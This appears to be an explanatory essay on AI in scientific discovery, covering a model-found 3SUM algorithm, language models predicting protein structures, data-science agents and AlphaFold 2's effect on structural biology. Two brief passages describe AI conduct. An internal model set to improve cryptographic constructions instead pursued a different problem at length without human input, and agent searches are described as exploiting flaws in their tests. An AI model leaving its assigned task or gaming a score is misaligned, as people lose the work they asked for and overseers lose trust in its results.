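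### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

Agents have made such breakthroughs in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Standard methods take about n² steps for the first problem and n³ for the second, and for decades nobody had lowered either exponent. Many computer scientists assumed that nobody could, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

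*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the assumption by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The gain has no practical use yet, because for a million numbers n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and the new method has enormous overheads.

An internal Anthropic model discovered the algorithm. An employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed a faster way to solve that problem, producing 16 million tokens (pieces of words) of output with no human input.

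The central step is a fast way to multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers, when only some entries of the result are needed. The algorithm starts from a recursive multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips every operation that contributes only to unneeded entries. Earlier papers had shown that a fast way to compute selected entries would also speed up 3SUM and shortest paths. Specialists had written most of those papers to show that the matrix problem was hard, since a fast method for it would give an implausibly fast one for 3SUM. Once the fast method existed, the same proofs gave faster algorithms for both problems. The famous consequences of the model's result therefore depended on many years of published work by people in the field.

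In September 2026, Anthropic gave the algorithm to Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT. They simplified it, explained it without the field's technical language, replaced one of the model's own steps with known results, and removed its reliance on random choices. They then extended the method to answer questions about single entries as the questions arrive, which refuted three more conjectures in some cases. They also worked out which of the field's other assumptions had been refuted and which had not. For instance, the result does not affect the four-number version of 3SUM.

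After the two specialists had finished the paper, Anthropic had a model verify the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The specialists were therefore not needed to establish that these results are correct. They mainly added generality and an explanation that other people could learn from, and they used Claude for help with the writing and with checking details.

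The two specialists had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Shyan Akmal, a student of Vassilevska Williams, wrote up these attempts in 2023. To test how much this earlier work helped, Vassilevska Williams later gave the notes to two publicly available Claude models, together with Coppersmith's paper and the paper that stated the three conjectures. Both models refuted conjectures from that paper in less than half an hour and found the algorithm behind the 3SUM result after a second request. Without the notes, both models failed in each of three attempts.

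She already knew that Coppersmith's paper contained the right identity, so the public models had an easier task than the internal one. Even so, they needed an idea from specialists, and the internal model did not. This suggests that having specialists on a project matters less for problems of this type as models improve. Richard Sutton's bitter lesson predicts this, although the general method here learned from the specialists' own papers.

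Successes like this one are also a selected sample. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics, including theoretical computer science. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, which implies that it tried more than 3,700. A low success rate does little harm when attempts are quick and a computer can check the results, but in a laboratory each failed attempt could take months.

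### Where no proof checker exists

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that how hard it is for a system to work without people depends on how easily and completely it can find out that it is wrong. A proof checker accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation for a new material takes hours and only estimates its stability. Making the material can take months, and then someone still has to interpret the result.

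They also argue that a model trained on published papers misses much of what laboratories know. Papers seldom mention which recipes need unwritten adjustments, or which readings come from the shape of the sample rather than the material. Most failed experiments are never published. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished records of failed syntheses, and it predicted the conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. Such records evidently contain useful information that a model can learn from once somebody shares them.

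Another of their examples is less convincing. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out, and he later won a Nobel Prize for it. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature would probably have discarded the observation. But human specialists also rejected it for years, so the case does not show that specialists are better than a model at accepting unexpected results.

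Miolane raises the more basic objection that text already contains some understanding of the world and raw measurements do not. On this view, a language model learns what people have concluded about proteins or crystals, which is different from learning how to reach a conclusion from new data.

### Asking a language model for a protein structure

Protein structure is a good test of this objection because language models are trained on a lot of text about proteins. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small general language model, write out the coordinates of 334 proteins. The model received each protein's sequence and, where available, its evolutionary relatives and similar known structures. Its average TM-score was 0.046 out of 1.

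The team then trained the model on questions about the structures of 1,000 proteins and on their three-dimensional shapes, and added a small network, a decoder, to turn its internal state into coordinates. The score rose to 0.169, still only about what two unrelated proteins score when compared. Even this gain came mostly from the decoder, since a decoder of the same design scored 0.174 when trained on the original model's internal state. Liu and colleagues were mainly trying to improve general reasoning, and the model's average accuracy on ten other benchmarks rose by 3.2 percentage points. They do not present the system as a competitive structure predictor.

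Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, got a far better result from a similar model, Qwen3-8B. Their system scored 0.840 on the same 334 proteins, compared with 0.832 for the 700-million-parameter version of SimpleFold. They kept the language model's weights fixed, trained about 700 million additional parameters inside it, and added a separate protein language model as the input stage. They trained the system with AlphaFold 2's measure of error on about 1.6 million structures, many of them AlphaFold predictions. SimpleFold was still ahead on two other test sets, for which Lu and colleagues had removed similar proteins from their training data.

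RumiFold shows that a general language model can learn to predict protein structures, but it learned mainly from structures, and much of the knowledge came from AlphaFold. Its earlier training on text helped, since the same method worked less well when the trained weights were replaced with shuffled or random ones. But training on text alone gave the model little ability to interpret a sequence. The original Qwen3-8B scored 0.110 at predicting proteins' functions from sequences given as text, compared with 0.683 for RumiFold.

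Specialized training can also make a model worse at other things. *Calpha* (2026) describes another general model that learned to produce structures using a pretrained part of SimpleFold. The general model's accuracy on 350 general knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%.

A language model does not have to predict structures itself. An agent can run AlphaFold 3, read the output and, with the right equipment, order an experiment. Lu and colleagues object that the agent then works from a text summary that leaves out much of what the specialized program computed. For most projects, knowing when to distrust the program probably matters more than this missing information. For example, AlphaFold 3 put ATP in the same place even after researchers had removed the amino acids that hold it there. An agent could learn about such failures from papers if somebody had already published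 them.

Nor do experiments settle a question automatically. The A-Lab had robots and an X-ray machine, but chemists disputed most of the compounds it reported.

### Agents that build predictive models

Structure prediction tests what a model can do by itself, but many agents now write programs that learn from data. In 2025 Eser Aygün and colleagues at Google described a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an analysis program while a search keeps the versions that score best. The system produced 40 methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard, and 14 models that forecast Covid-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

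These results resemble those of Kaggle's early contests, because other people had already chosen the problem, the data and the score. The approach also risks the kind of data leakage that probably inflated one program's score after the RNA contest on Kaggle. A search that tries many programs will exploit any flaw in the test, so somebody has to know that the test is sound.

Agents did less well in the 2026 AgentDS benchmark, whose tasks come from industries such as healthcare and insurance. Working alone, they scored around or below the median human participant, and the best entries came from people who worked with AI. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

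Agents also seem to have trouble noticing that an assumption has failed. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which language models in simulated research could extend known results step by step but consistently missed signs that they should abandon a hypothesis. They also cite a 2026 study by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, and the tools and instructions built around it for only 1.5%. If that holds generally, fixing the problem may take a better model rather than extra tools.

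### Structural biologists after AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is an early case of AI taking over a central task in a specialized field. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein combined databases of protein research to study how specialists responded. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) reports that the number of papers using experimental methods to determine structures did not fall after AlphaFold 2 came out, and that structural biologists kept publishing in the best journals.

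Researchers had started to combine predictions with experiments. Predictions can be wrong about parts of a protein or about its variants, and experiments have errors of their own, so agreement between the two gives researchers more confidence. Hill and Stein also found large increases in research on proteins that previously had no known structure. For example, a group with plenty of expertise in zebrafish reproduction had identified an important protein but lacked the expertise to determine its structure. The group used AlphaFold's prediction in place of that expertise to plan further experiments, and published the work in *Cell*.

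Hill and Stein found no significant effect on drug development so far. Hill attributes this to drug discovery having so many slow steps that automating any one of them makes little difference. The steady number of papers is weaker evidence that experts remain necessary, because experiments can take years and some papers must report work that began before AlphaFold 2. The steady number also does not show how many structural biologists the field will need.

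### Which uses of domain knowledge models now supply

The answer differs for the five points at which domain knowledge enters a project.

- Designing the model is where general models can help most. The relevant facts are usually in print, as they were for AlphaFold 2, and agents can try many designs quickly if they have a score to improve.
- Judging the output is something the best models now do better than some specialists when the output is a calculation or a proof. With measurements, they can at least compare a result with the literature. A model that knew the published genetics of *E. coli* might have caught the enzyme program's mistake about YciO.
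- Choosing baselines and tests is only partly covered. The rules against data leakage are in every textbook, but an agent that is told to raise a score has no particular reason to question the score.
- Understanding how the data were made is the hardest part to get from text. In some of the projects that Nithya Sambasivan's team studied, field staff had changed how they measured something without telling the developers. No model can learn that from the literature, and a specialist would have to ask the staff too.
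- Choosing the question still falls mostly to people. Bisht and colleagues had 12 leading models from four providers propose hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the models converged on similar ideas. The 3SUM algorithm is a partial exception, since nobody had asked the model to look for it.
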